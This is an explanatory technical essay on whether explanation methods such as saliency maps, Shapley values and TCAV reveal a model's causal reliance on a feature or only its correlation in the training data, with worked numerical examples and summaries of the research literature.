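# Does an explanation method show a feature's causal effect on a model, or only its correlation in the data?

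## What the question asks, and how data could enter an explanation

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each of several labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the scores using millions of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the scores match the labels on a large set of example pictures. Anyone with the weights can inspect them, but this doesn't explain why a picture got a particular label. Explanation methods are meant to provide that explanation. One common family gives each input feature a number, called its attribution, for a single prediction. Drawing the pixels' attributions as an image produces a saliency map, which is bright where the method assigns high importance.

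People use saliency maps to look for models that depend on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency*, a 2022 tutorial from the research group Google PAIR, compares a network trained on photographs in which every cat had a watermark in the corner with one trained on photographs without watermarks. The two did about equally well on test pictures where the cats again had watermarks, but on a different set of pictures the first network called almost every animal a dog. Covering the corner with a black box changed its prediction, and most of the brightest pixels in its saliency maps were in the watermark area. The best-known demonstration is similar. In 2019, a saliency method highlighted a photographer's watermark in a horse-versus-car task (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues,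 *Feature salience*, 2026).

A watermark may appear bright on a map for at least three reasons. The network's output may depend on the watermark. The watermark may correlate with the label in the data, and the method may somehow pick up that correlation. Or the method may respond to the watermark because it is a bright, sharp-edged thing in the picture. In the tutorial's example, the black box shows that the output does depend on the watermark, but the watermark also correlates with the label and is bright and sharp-edged, so we can't tell from the map alone why it highlights the watermark.

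### Association, reliance and attribution

Association is the statistical dependence between the cue and the label in a dataset. Computing it does not require a model. One measure is the share of cats among pictures with a watermark minus the share among pictures without one.

Reliance is a property of a model: how much the output changes when the cue alone changes. The important word is "alone". Sorting existing pictures by whether they contain the cue will not do, since those pictures differ in other ways too. Somebody has to set the cue to a chosen value and leave the rest as it was, an intervention that the literature on causality writes do(c = 1). Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f in this way, averaged over images I:

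E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

They illustrate it with a dataset in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. If the data are varied enough for the classifier to recognise bicycles without help from the cars, editing the cars out of the bicycle pictures hardly changes the bicycle score. The classifier's reliance on cars is about zero despite the strong correlation. Such edits can be hard to make. Painting over some pixels is easy, but measuring the effect of a doctor's sex on a "doctor" classifier would require the same picture with a woman in the same clothes and pose.

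Finally, an attribution is the number an explanation method returns for a feature. It does not necessarily measure how much the model relies on that feature, although the name suggests it does. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, observed that the field had no consensus on what "attribution" means, and that this had led to many competing methods with little systematic evaluation.

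A fourth quantity, the cue's causal role in the world outside the model, is not at issue here. A hospital's tag on an X-ray does not make anyone ill, but a model's output can depend on it heavily. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish the two roles by treating the numbers fed into the program as separate variables from the real features they record. The inputs cause the output because the program computes the output from them, and no other causal knowledge is needed to work out the effect of intervening on the inputs.

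Some users do want to know about the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response, who cares little about any particular model. It contrasts this biologist with a refused loan applicant, who needs to know what the bank's own model responds to. An explanation that spreads credit over correlated features may be useful to the biologist, but it is misleading for the applicant, because changing a feature that the model does not use will not get the loan approved.

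### Two models with the same data

For example, suppose a signal s is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals s. A cue c, also 0 or 1, equals s in 90% of cases. Model A outputs 0.6s + 0.4c, and Model B outputs s.

With a cut-off at 0.5, both models get every case right. Model A outputs 0.6 when s = 1 and the cue is missing, and 0.4 when s = 0 and the cue is present, so both outputs fall on the correct side of the cut-off. Accuracy therefore does not show which model uses the cue. *AttributionLab* (2023), which builds networks by hand so that their true attributions are known, warns more generally against assuming that a model with 100% accuracy on a dataset has learned the true labelling rule.

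The observational expectation is the average output over the cases that have the cue, so s changes along with c. The interventional expectation is the average output when c is set by hand and s keeps its usual distribution.

| | Model A: 0.6s + 0.4c | Model B: s |
|---|---|---|
| Average output over cases with c = 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Average output over cases with c = 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Difference, comparing cases | 0.88 | 0.80 |
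| Average output under do(c = 1) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Average output under do(c = 0) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Difference, setting the cue | 0.40 | 0 |

Comparing cases gives 0.88 for a model that uses the cue and 0.80 for one that does not, which barely separates them, while setting the cue gives 0.40 and 0, respectively.

Each number in the first pair adds the effect of the cue c to an effect of the signal s, which is correlated with it. Cases with the cue have s = 1 with probability 0.9 and cases without it with probability 0.1, so s differs by 0.8 on average between the groups. For model A, the difference in output is 0.4 from c plus 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from s. For model B, it is 0 from c plus 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 from s. The less a model depends on the cue, the more it depends on the signal, and most of that added dependence still appears in the difference between groups because the signal and cue are correlated.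 If c were unrelated to s, the contribution from s would vanish and both comparisons would give 0.40 for model A and 0 for model B.

### Which cases can tell the accounts apart

The cue may or may not be associated with the label, and the model may or may not rely on it. For each combination, the table shows what attribution the cue should get if attributions follow reliance and what it should get if they follow association.

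| | Model relies on the cue | Model does not rely on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Cue associated with the label | Reliance: high. Association: high. | Reliance: none. Association: high. |
| Cue not associated with the label | Reliance: high. Association: none. | Reliance: none. Association: none. |

Only the top-right and bottom-left cells can distinguish between the two accounts. In the usual demonstration, which belongs in the top-left cell, researchers plant a watermark on one class, train a network, and show that the map highlights the watermark. The usual control, a network trained on pictures without the watermark, belongs in the bottom-right cell. Both accounts predict the seemingly convincing contrast between these two results.

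Varying the strength of the planted correlation does little to separate causal effect from correlation, because a network trained on a stronger correlation usually relies on it more. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports such a series for networks that distinguish zebras from horses. As the share of watermarked images rose beyond 25%, the change in accuracy due to the watermark grew from 3.6% to 50%, at which point the network used only the watermark. The watermark's average attribution rank among twelve image segments went from about 2.3 to 1.5. Attribution therefore rose along with both the network's reliance on the watermark and the watermark's correlation with the class. The rank also changed little while reliance grew greatly, so even if it is a sign of reliance, it is not a good measure of how much the network relies on the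 watermark.

The two informative cells reveal different faults. In the top right, where the cars and bicycles belong, a method influenced by association will give credit to something the model ignores. The bottom left holds cues that a model uses even though they are not associated with the label, and a method that depended on association would miss the model's reliance on them. A comparison of cases like the one in the example would fail in the top right and pass in the bottom left, because it includes the reliance plus something extra. A method has to get both cells right before one can say that it reports reliance.

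Visual prominence, or how much part of a picture stands out by brightness or contrast, complicates all four cells. A method that responds to it will highlight a white watermark in all four. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in a picture and uses neither a model nor training data. They found that some of the maps were strikingly similar to that output. Separating prominence from reliance requires more than one map. One option is to show the same picture to two models that differ in how much they rely on the cue. Prominence is then identical, so any difference between the maps must come from the models. Another is to change how much the cue stands out while keeping reliance the same.

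### How the methods produce a map

The simplest map is the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) took the score S that a trained network gives to one class and computed ∂S/∂x for every pixel x. The size of this gradient measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in that pixel, and one backward pass through the network gives the values for all pixels. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the picture, because the raw gradient can fluctuate sharply between pictures that look the same to a person.

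Gradients can miss reliance altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero and the only input gets no credit. Their Integrated Gradients method starts from a baseline x′, usually a black image, adds up the gradients along the straight line to the actual picture, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

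(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These attributions sum to the difference between the function's outputs for the picture and the baseline. An input that the function ignores gets exactly zero.

Other methods alter the backward pass. Deconvolution, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), runs a chosen activation back through the layers to the pixels and lets only positive signals through. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced Guided Backprop, which also blocks the signal at units that were inactive in the forward pass, and notes that the two methods "do not compute a true gradient". *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score down layer by layer as "relevance" until it reaches the pixels. Grad-CAM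 stops at the last convolutional layer, which produces a stack of coarse feature maps. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part.

Occlusion and LIME change the input and record what happens to the output. To test occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a picture and noted the score at each position. In one example, the network recognised a Pomeranian until the square covered the dog's face, and then predicted "tennis ball" from the ball still visible. LIME hides many combinations of regions, fits a small linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses that model's coefficients as the attributions.

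In the two-model example, the gradient for the cue is 0.4 in model A and 0 in model B, whatever the input. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same values when the cue is present. When the cue is absent, it gives 0 for both models because the cue's value equals the baseline, even though the cue's absence lowers model A's output from 1 to 0.6. Smilkov and colleagues point out another side effect of multiplying by the input: if black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. Missing cues can also be a problem without multiplication. In a tutorial, Google PAIR used squared gradients on a network whose training set had watermarks on half of the cats. The network classified many unmarked cats as dogs, and very few of the maps highlighted the empty corner, though Google PAIR acknowledges that some of these errors may have come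 from poor training rather than the missing watermark.

### Where the training data could get in

Most explanation methods involve no learning, so they do not learn correlations from the data. Computing a gradient at fixed weights requires only the function and one input, not training examples. Zeiler and Fergus wrote that their deconvolution network was "not used in any learning capacity, just as a probe" of a network already trained. LIME does fit a model, but to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of one picture, and it never uses the labels. Associations in the data can still influence an attribution in four ways.

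Data can first enter an explanation through the model's weights. Training data shape the weights, so a correlation in the data can lead the model to rely on a feature. A method that reports this reliance is not making an error, even though the reliance is a consequence of the correlation. In the example, models A and B fit the same data equally well, but their gradients differ.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether this route affects the maps. They shuffled the training labels, trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them, and compared the resulting maps with those of normally trained networks. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop maps still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit. Integrated Gradients maps changed in sign but kept the digit's shape, so an analyst judging by eye could mistake them for legitimate explanations.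 In a companion test, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones from the top layer down, and Guided Backprop maps did not change.

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) argued that Guided Backprop and deconvolution essentially recover part of the image, whatever the network decides. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the verdict on Guided Backprop, finding that the outcome of the random-weights tests depends on the task. Guided Backprop passed when the pictures contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. Passing the shuffled-label test is weak evidence on whether a map shows a feature's causal effect or its correlation in the data. Shuffling the labels destroys the feature's association with the label and also changes the model's reliance on the feature, so a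 map that responds to shuffling could be following either.

The second way data can enter an explanation is through what a method substitutes for a removed feature. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 methods as variations on feature removal, and their substitutes differ widely. Occlusion uses zeros and LIME for images uses default values, while others draw replacements from the data, use a generative model, or train separate models without the feature.

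The choice matters even in the two-model example. Take model A with s = 1 and c = 1, where the output is 1, and remove the cue:

- Replace c with zero, and the output falls by 0.4.
- Draw c from its overall distribution, half ones and half zeros, and it falls by 0.2 on average.
- Draw c from the cases that have s = 1, and it falls by 0.04, because 90% of the replacements are the cue again.

The model, the input and the reliance are the same in all three. The last option can also give credit to a feature the model does not use. If we keep c = 1 in model B, remove s and draw its replacement from cases with the cue, the average output is 0.9, compared with 0.5 when nothing is known. The cue appears to have added 0.4, although it is not in the model. Methods that average over many such combinations, as Shapley values do, can include this credit in the final attribution.

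Filling in without regard to the data also has a drawback, because it produces inputs unlike anything in training. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a score may drop for that reason alone. They turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of unnatural inputs, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. Goyal and colleagues make roughly the same distinction. Because the pixels of a given image determine the output, they see no room for confounding in most methods that explain single predictions, except possibly those that alter pixels using a model of the data.

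The third way data can enter an explanation is through example sets. Some methods explain a whole class using concepts such as "car" rather than pixels, and a person has to supply pictures that show the concept. TCAV, the best-known of these methods, finds a direction in the network's internal activations associated with those pictures and tests whether the class score rises along it. If most of the car pictures also show roads or bicycles, the direction may represent those too.

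The last way is to train the explainer itself to produce attributions for new inputs from patterns it found in many earlier ones. This is "learning" in the ordinary sense, and correlations in the data can enter the explanation even when the model being explained does not use them. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) is the extreme case. It estimates attributions for tables of data from the inputs and the model's predictions, with no access to the model, so it cannot change an input and see what the model does. *ExplainerPFN* describes the resulting explanations as "true to the data" by necessity.

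## Shapley values for a feature the model does not read

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as the team and divide among them the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output. SHAP, a popular software library based on a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee, computes Shapley values for many kinds of model.

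Let v(S) be the model's expected output when we know only the features in the set S. Learning feature i as well changes this by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), and the size of the change depends on what we knew already. The Shapley value averages it over every order in which we could learn the n features:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Two features have two orders, so the value of feature 2 is the average of v({2}) − v(∅) and v({1,2}) − v({1}).

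The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four of Shapley's axioms. The values must add up to the total, features that always contribute equally must get equal values, and the values for a weighted sum of games must be the weighted sum of the values for each game. The fourth, the dummy axiom, gives zero to any feature that never changes v. But a feature can change v without changing the model's output, so the axiom does not guarantee that a feature the model does not read gets zero.

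The trouble is that a model needs a number for every input, so computing v(S) means filling in the features outside S. The two common ways to do it use the observational and interventional expectations from the earlier example, extended to sets of features:

- Observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where the other features keep their usual joint distribution.

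Many papers call these "conditional" and "marginal", or "on-manifold" and "off-manifold". The manifold is the region of input space where real data lie. The two give the same result when the features are independent.

### A feature with an exact copy

Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a model that reads only one of its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data.

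| Features known | v, observational | v, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | x₁ | x₁ |
| x₂ only | x₂, which equals x₁ | 1/2 |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

The columns differ only when we know x₂ alone. Among cases with x₂ = 1, x₁ is always 1, so the average output is 1. If we instead set x₂ to 1 and draw x₁ from its usual distribution, the average output stays at 1/2, because the model does not read x₂.

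Under the observational choice, the value of feature 2 is

φ₂ = ½ [(x₁ − ½) + (x₁ − x₁)] = x₁/2 − ¼

This is +1/4 when both features are 1 and −1/4 when both are 0. Feature 1 gets the same amount, although it alone determines the output. Under the interventional choice,

φ₂ = ½ [(½ − ½) + (x₁ − x₁)] = 0

and feature 1 gets all of x₁ − ½.

In 2019, Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a stricter version of Shapley's dummy axiom, in which a feature must get zero if changing it never changes f. Janzing and colleagues call this requirement sensitivity. The observational result satisfies the original axiom, since learning x₂ changes v, but it violates sensitivity. A method that violates sensitivity can wrongly flag a feature that has no effect on the model.

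The copy does not have to be exact. In the earlier example of models A and B, the cue matches the signal in 90% of cases. For an input with both present, the Shapley values are:

| | Model A: 0.6s + 0.4c | Model B: s |
|---|---|---|
| Cue, observational | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Signal, observational | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Cue, interventional | 0.20 | 0 |
| Signal, interventional | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The observational values for the cue are nearly the same in the two models, even though only model A uses it. A value of 0.20 for the cue could be an interventional value for a model that uses the cue or an observational value for one that doesn't, so a reader needs to know which variant produced it.

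When one feature is an exact copy of another, observational Shapley values contain no information about which of the two the model reads. The functions x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 return the same output for every case in the data. An observational expectation averages only over such cases, so all three functions get the same observational values, x₁/2 − ¼ for each feature. Interventional values give all the credit to feature 1 for the first function, all of it to feature 2 for the second, and half to each for the third. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) uses functions like these to separate two meanings of "irrelevant". A feature can be irrelevant because it adds no information about the label once the other features are known, which is true of either copy whichever function we choose. It can also be irrelevant because the function ignores it, which depends on the function.

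### Why an intervention leaves the other inputs alone

In general, working out the effect of an intervention takes knowledge of what causes what. If season affects temperature, then changing the season changes the temperature too, and drawing temperature from its usual distribution would be wrong. Janzing and colleagues avoid this because, as described earlier, they separate the program's inputs from the real features that the inputs record. The marginal expectation then follows in three steps:

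1. An intervention overwrites the inputs in S. It does not touch the real features.
2. No input affects another input, so the remaining inputs still match their real features and keep their usual joint distribution.
3. The expected output is therefore the average of f(x_S, X_rest), which is the marginal expectation.

Pasting a watermark onto a photograph of a dog doesn't change the animal. The intervention breaks the link between the watermark and the animal but keeps the links among everything else in the picture, such as between the dog's ears and its fur.

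Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the observational expectation. Because this is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal expectation by assuming that features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues reversed the usual view of SHAP by arguing that the marginal expectation was the right quantity and that these improvements led away from it.

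### Linear models, and two experiments with a built-in winner

For a linear model with coefficients β, Chen and colleagues give the interventional value as

φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the feature's mean. Correlations between features do not enter. They do enter the observational values. Chen and colleagues take the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features that have mean 0 and variance 1. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have correlation ρ, the observational values work out to 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so as the correlation approaches 1 the two features end up with 2.5 each.

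A zero also does not prove that the model ignores a feature, because under the formula a feature with a large coefficient gets zero whenever its value is average. In nonlinear models, contributions can cancel. Suppose two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and f(0,0) = 0, f(0,1) = 3, f(1,0) = 1 and f(1,1) = 0. At the input (1, 1), learning x₂ first raises the expected output from 1 to 1.5, and learning it second lowers the expected output from 0.5 to 0. The Shapley value of x₂ is therefore zero, although changing x₂ always changes the output. Raskutti and colleagues say that this is why the guarantee holds in only one direction, but that nobody has shown such cancellation to be common in practice. Looking at many inputs makes both problems easier to spot.

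Janzing and colleagues also compared interventional and observational Shapley values numerically. They generated correlated data with 3 and 10 features, set some coefficients of a linear model to zero, and compared both kinds of value with βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). They then did the same 1,000 times with linear models fitted to smartphone sensor readings. The interventional values came closer, which was guaranteed because βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. The experiment therefore can't show which definition is right, but it does show how much the observational values differ from this quantity on real, correlated data.

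The result of Chen and colleagues' loan experiment also follows from the definitions. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant they ranked the features by each kind of Shapley value, then set the top features to their means one after another, up to ten, and recorded how much the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell far more with the interventional ranking. In a logistic regression the log odds are linear in the features, so setting a feature to its mean lowers them by exactly βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the feature's interventional Shapley value. No other ranking can therefore do better on this test. The test matches what a refused applicant might want to know, but its result is not independent evidence for either definition.

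### Body mass index and 40 genes

In the same paper's clearest real-data example of a false alarm, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in the US health survey NHANES. Its inputs were age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They then computed Shapley values for those four features and body mass index (BMI), which was not an input. BMI got no credit under the interventional choice but some under the observational choice, and the other features' shares shrank as a result. Much of BMI's credit presumably came from waist circumference, which is closely correlated with BMI.

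Observational values therefore depend on which columns the analyst includes, even when the extra columns play no part in the prediction. This makes them awkward to read as a description of the model. Chen and colleagues see a possible use for this behavior. If a lender leaves race out of a model but the model reproduces its effect through correlated features, race can still receive a nonzero observational value, which reveals the problem. They add that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find such proxies.

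They support the observational choice with an experiment on genes. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes affected the response. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. When several genes are correlated, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and it may keep the wrong one. Ranking genes by observational value recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional value, at every point in the list.

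Sharing credit helps here because a causal gene that the Lasso dropped can get credit through a correlated gene that it kept. The same sharing caused the false alarm about BMI in the mortality model.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, whose penalty spreads coefficients over correlated features. Interventional values now recovered more of the true genes, and Chen and colleagues judged this solution about as effective as using observational values. Computing the observational values had taken six hours on a laptop, while fitting and tuning the Elastic Net took seconds. Observational values were therefore one of two ways to solve a problem that the Lasso had created, even in the example meant to favour them.

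### Does the choice depend on the purpose?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the right choice depends on whether one wants to be "true to the model" or "true to the data". The claim that interventional values are true to the model holds up well, because they are zero for features outside the model and follow the coefficients of a linear model exactly. Chen and colleagues also say that being true to the model is best for most applications of explainable AI.

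"True to the data" is a less accurate description of the observational values. The label does not appear in E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. If a model ignores a feature that is independent of all the others, the feature gets zero, however well it predicts the label. If the model has learned something false, the observational values distribute the false predictions over correlated features. They describe the information each feature provides about the model's output. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which mainly uses them, quotes a similar description, in which credit depends on what a feature tells us about the output and not on whether the feature appears in the model's formula.

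Someone interested in the data can ignore the model's predictions. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes several measures based on the lowest prediction error achievable with a given set of features. One is a Shapley value, which shares credit among correlated features. Another, conditional importance, counts only the improvement from adding a feature after all the others. If a feature has an exact copy in the data, the Shapley measure splits the credit equally between the two, while conditional importance gives both zero. The biologist who decides to be true to the data therefore still has to choose between these measures.

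None of these measures finds causes on its own. Shapley values based on prediction error are especially likely to give a feature a nonzero value. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), with one common choice of the value function v, a feature gets zero only if it is independent of the label and of every other feature. In the gene experiment this was harmless, since the output was a list of candidates for further testing and a few extra ones made little difference.

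### Inputs that could not exist

The main objection to the interventional choice is that it evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. In the example with an exact copy, computing v({2}) for x₂ = 1 requires the model's output at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, but the two features are always equal in the data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues against interventional values for this reason. It proposes computing observational values by training a network either to fill in missing features realistically or to estimate v directly. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that labels any picture with many random black pixels a dog. If the explanation method removes pixels by blackening them, its explanation for a picture of a real dog may largely reflect this quirk.

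An attacker can also manipulate interventional values, because they depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on models that base their decisions about real people entirely on a sensitive feature such as race. The attackers could change a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs alone, until race got no credit. The model still based its decisions about real people on race, but an auditor using interventional values would miss that reliance.

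One reply is that the model does produce these outputs on strange inputs, and that its reliance on a feature includes how it behaves on them. This is correct but doesn't help the auditor much, because the auditor cares about the people the model will be used to assess.

A better reply is that a method restricted to realistic inputs cannot show which copy the model reads. The three functions agree on all the data and differ only at the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur, so such a method must treat them as the same function. When a cue always accompanies the signal, measuring the model's reliance on either one requires changing one without the other, which necessarily produces an input that the training data did not contain.

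Correlations in real data are usually imperfect, so an intervention that separates two correlated features can produce an input that is unusual but possible. If the cue matches the signal in 90% of cases, for example, the other 10% contain one without the other. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a compromise that keeps interventions but restricts them to the region where data lie. This would catch the attack as long as the data include people who differ in race but are otherwise similar. If one feature were an exact copy of the other, no realistic input would separate them, and the method could not test their effects separately.

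Observational Shapley values also require estimating how each set of features depends on every other set, and errors in those estimates end up in the explanation. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) reduces the computation by using pretrained networks that can estimate each expectation without retraining. This method was the most accurate in most of the paper's tests. In the rest, it was only slightly worse than the best method and much faster. It makes observational values easier to obtain but doesn't change what they measure, so the feature with an exact copy would still get half of the credit.

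### Causes outside the model

Both choices ignore how features influence one another in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) drops the separation between real features and program inputs. It defines v(S) as the model's expected output after an intervention on the real features in S, including any effects that intervention has on the other features.

In their example, a linear model predicts bicycle rentals as β times the temperature x₂ and ignores the season x₁. Both features have mean zero, and the expected temperature for a given season is αx₁. If season affects temperature, setting the season shifts the expected prediction from 0 to αβx₁. Setting it after the temperature is already fixed changes nothing. The average of the two gives season a value of ½αβx₁, all of it an indirect effect. Other causal relations between the two features can produce the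 same data but a different value for x₁:

| How the features are related | Interventional | Observational | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ affects x₂ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |
| x₂ affects x₁ | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| A third factor affects both | 0 | ½αβx₁ | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | ½αβx₁ | ½αβx₁ |

The observational column is constant because every row uses the same data. Only the causal values depend on the direction of influence, which an analyst has to supply. Heskes and colleagues ask for a rough ordering of the features and a judgement on whether features at the same level influence each other or share a common cause.

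They also tried the method on real rental data from Washington, D.C., with a tree-based model whose inputs included season and weather. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional explanations were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions mostly to temperature. The causal explanations differed between the days because 13°C is cool for October and mild for December.

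A nonzero causal value for a feature that the model does not read can therefore be correct. Consider a lender whose model reads income but not education. If more education would raise an applicant's income, it would also raise the chance of a loan, and a causal value can reflect this. An interventional value of zero for education is also correct, because editing that field on the form would not change the model's output. An applicant might reasonably want to know either the effect of getting more education or the effect of editing the form.

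For a watermark, the causal and interventional Shapley values should agree. A photographer's watermark does not affect the animal in the picture, so both values are zero for the watermark in model B. Only its observational value is nonzero.

Causal Shapley values use assumptions about causes in the world to explain a model. Some users want to do the reverse and infer causes in the world from the model's behaviour. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which this is possible. It considers the average change in a model's prediction when one input goes from 0 to 1 and the others stay the same. A nonzero change identifies a direct cause of the outcome if the model has learned the true conditional probabilities, the data show every dependence that the causal relations imply and no others, no relevant variable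 is missing, and no input is a consequence of the outcome. A model of drownings that includes ice cream sales but not the weather does not meet these strict conditions, so its real reliance on ice cream sales will wrongly suggest that ice cream causes drownings.

### Current practice and software

The debate continues, but recent work mostly agrees on what each variant measures. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the interventional variant as natural for debugging and the observational variant as natural for measuring predictive importance under the observed data. They say the choice of v is often the most consequential decision in a Shapley analysis, and they endorse the recommendation that every paper name the variant it used. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops statistics for the observational variant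 but acknowledges that the interventional one has a principled causal interpretation, which is why much recent work has adopted it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional variant the most common.

Software packages differ in which variant they use. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method in the SHAP library, uses the interventional variant by default. The R package shapr specialises in the observational one. According to SHAP's documentation, its explainer for models built from decision trees uses the interventional variant if the analyst supplies a background dataset, and otherwise a third variant called "tree path dependent". This has been the default since version 0.47, released in March 2025 according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). The tree explainer in shapiq, another Python library, uses the path-dependent variant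 by default.

The path-dependent variant follows the tree from the top. At a split on a known feature, it takes the matching branch. At a split on an unknown feature, it averages the branches, weighted by how many training examples went down each. A feature that appears nowhere in the tree gets zero. But *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) proves that the result depends on the tree's structure as well as its predictions. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives an example in which a feature gets a positive value in one tree and a negative value in another, even though the two trees make identical predictions.

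We can reproduce the problem with model B, whose output equals the signal. If the model is a tree with a single split on the signal, the cue gets a value of zero. A second tree splits on the cue first and then on the signal in both branches. It makes the same predictions as the first, so its output still does not depend on the cue. But when the cue is known and the signal is unknown, the program follows the branch for c = 1, where 90% of the training examples have the signal, and returns 0.9 instead of 0.5. The cue gets a value of 0.20, the same wrong value as under the observational choice. A standard training algorithm would not build this tree from such simple data, but large ensembles contain many splits, and an analyst who leaves out the background dataset has no guarantee that a feature with no effect on the output will get zero.

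## Coloured bars: a concept the model ignores

An image classifier takes pixels as input, but people usually want to know about larger concepts, such as whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) to answer such questions. An analyst defines a concept by collecting pictures that show it, sometimes only 30, and the network needs no retraining. Goyal and colleagues later found a case where TCAV gave its highest possible score to a concept that the network ignored.

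### How TCAV works

1. Choose a layer of the network, and run the concept pictures and a set of random pictures through it. Each picture produces a list of numbers, its activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points. The direction at right angles to its boundary, towards the concept pictures, is the concept activation vector v.
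3. For each picture x of the class in question, measure how fast the class score h rises as the activations a(x) move in that direction: S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v.
4. The TCAV score is the share of those pictures for which S(x) is positive.

A score of 1.0 means that a small step towards the concept would raise the class score for every picture in the class. An irrelevant concept should get about 0.5. Since random pictures also produce a direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. The score uses only the sign of S, so a tiny sensitivity counts as much as a large one.

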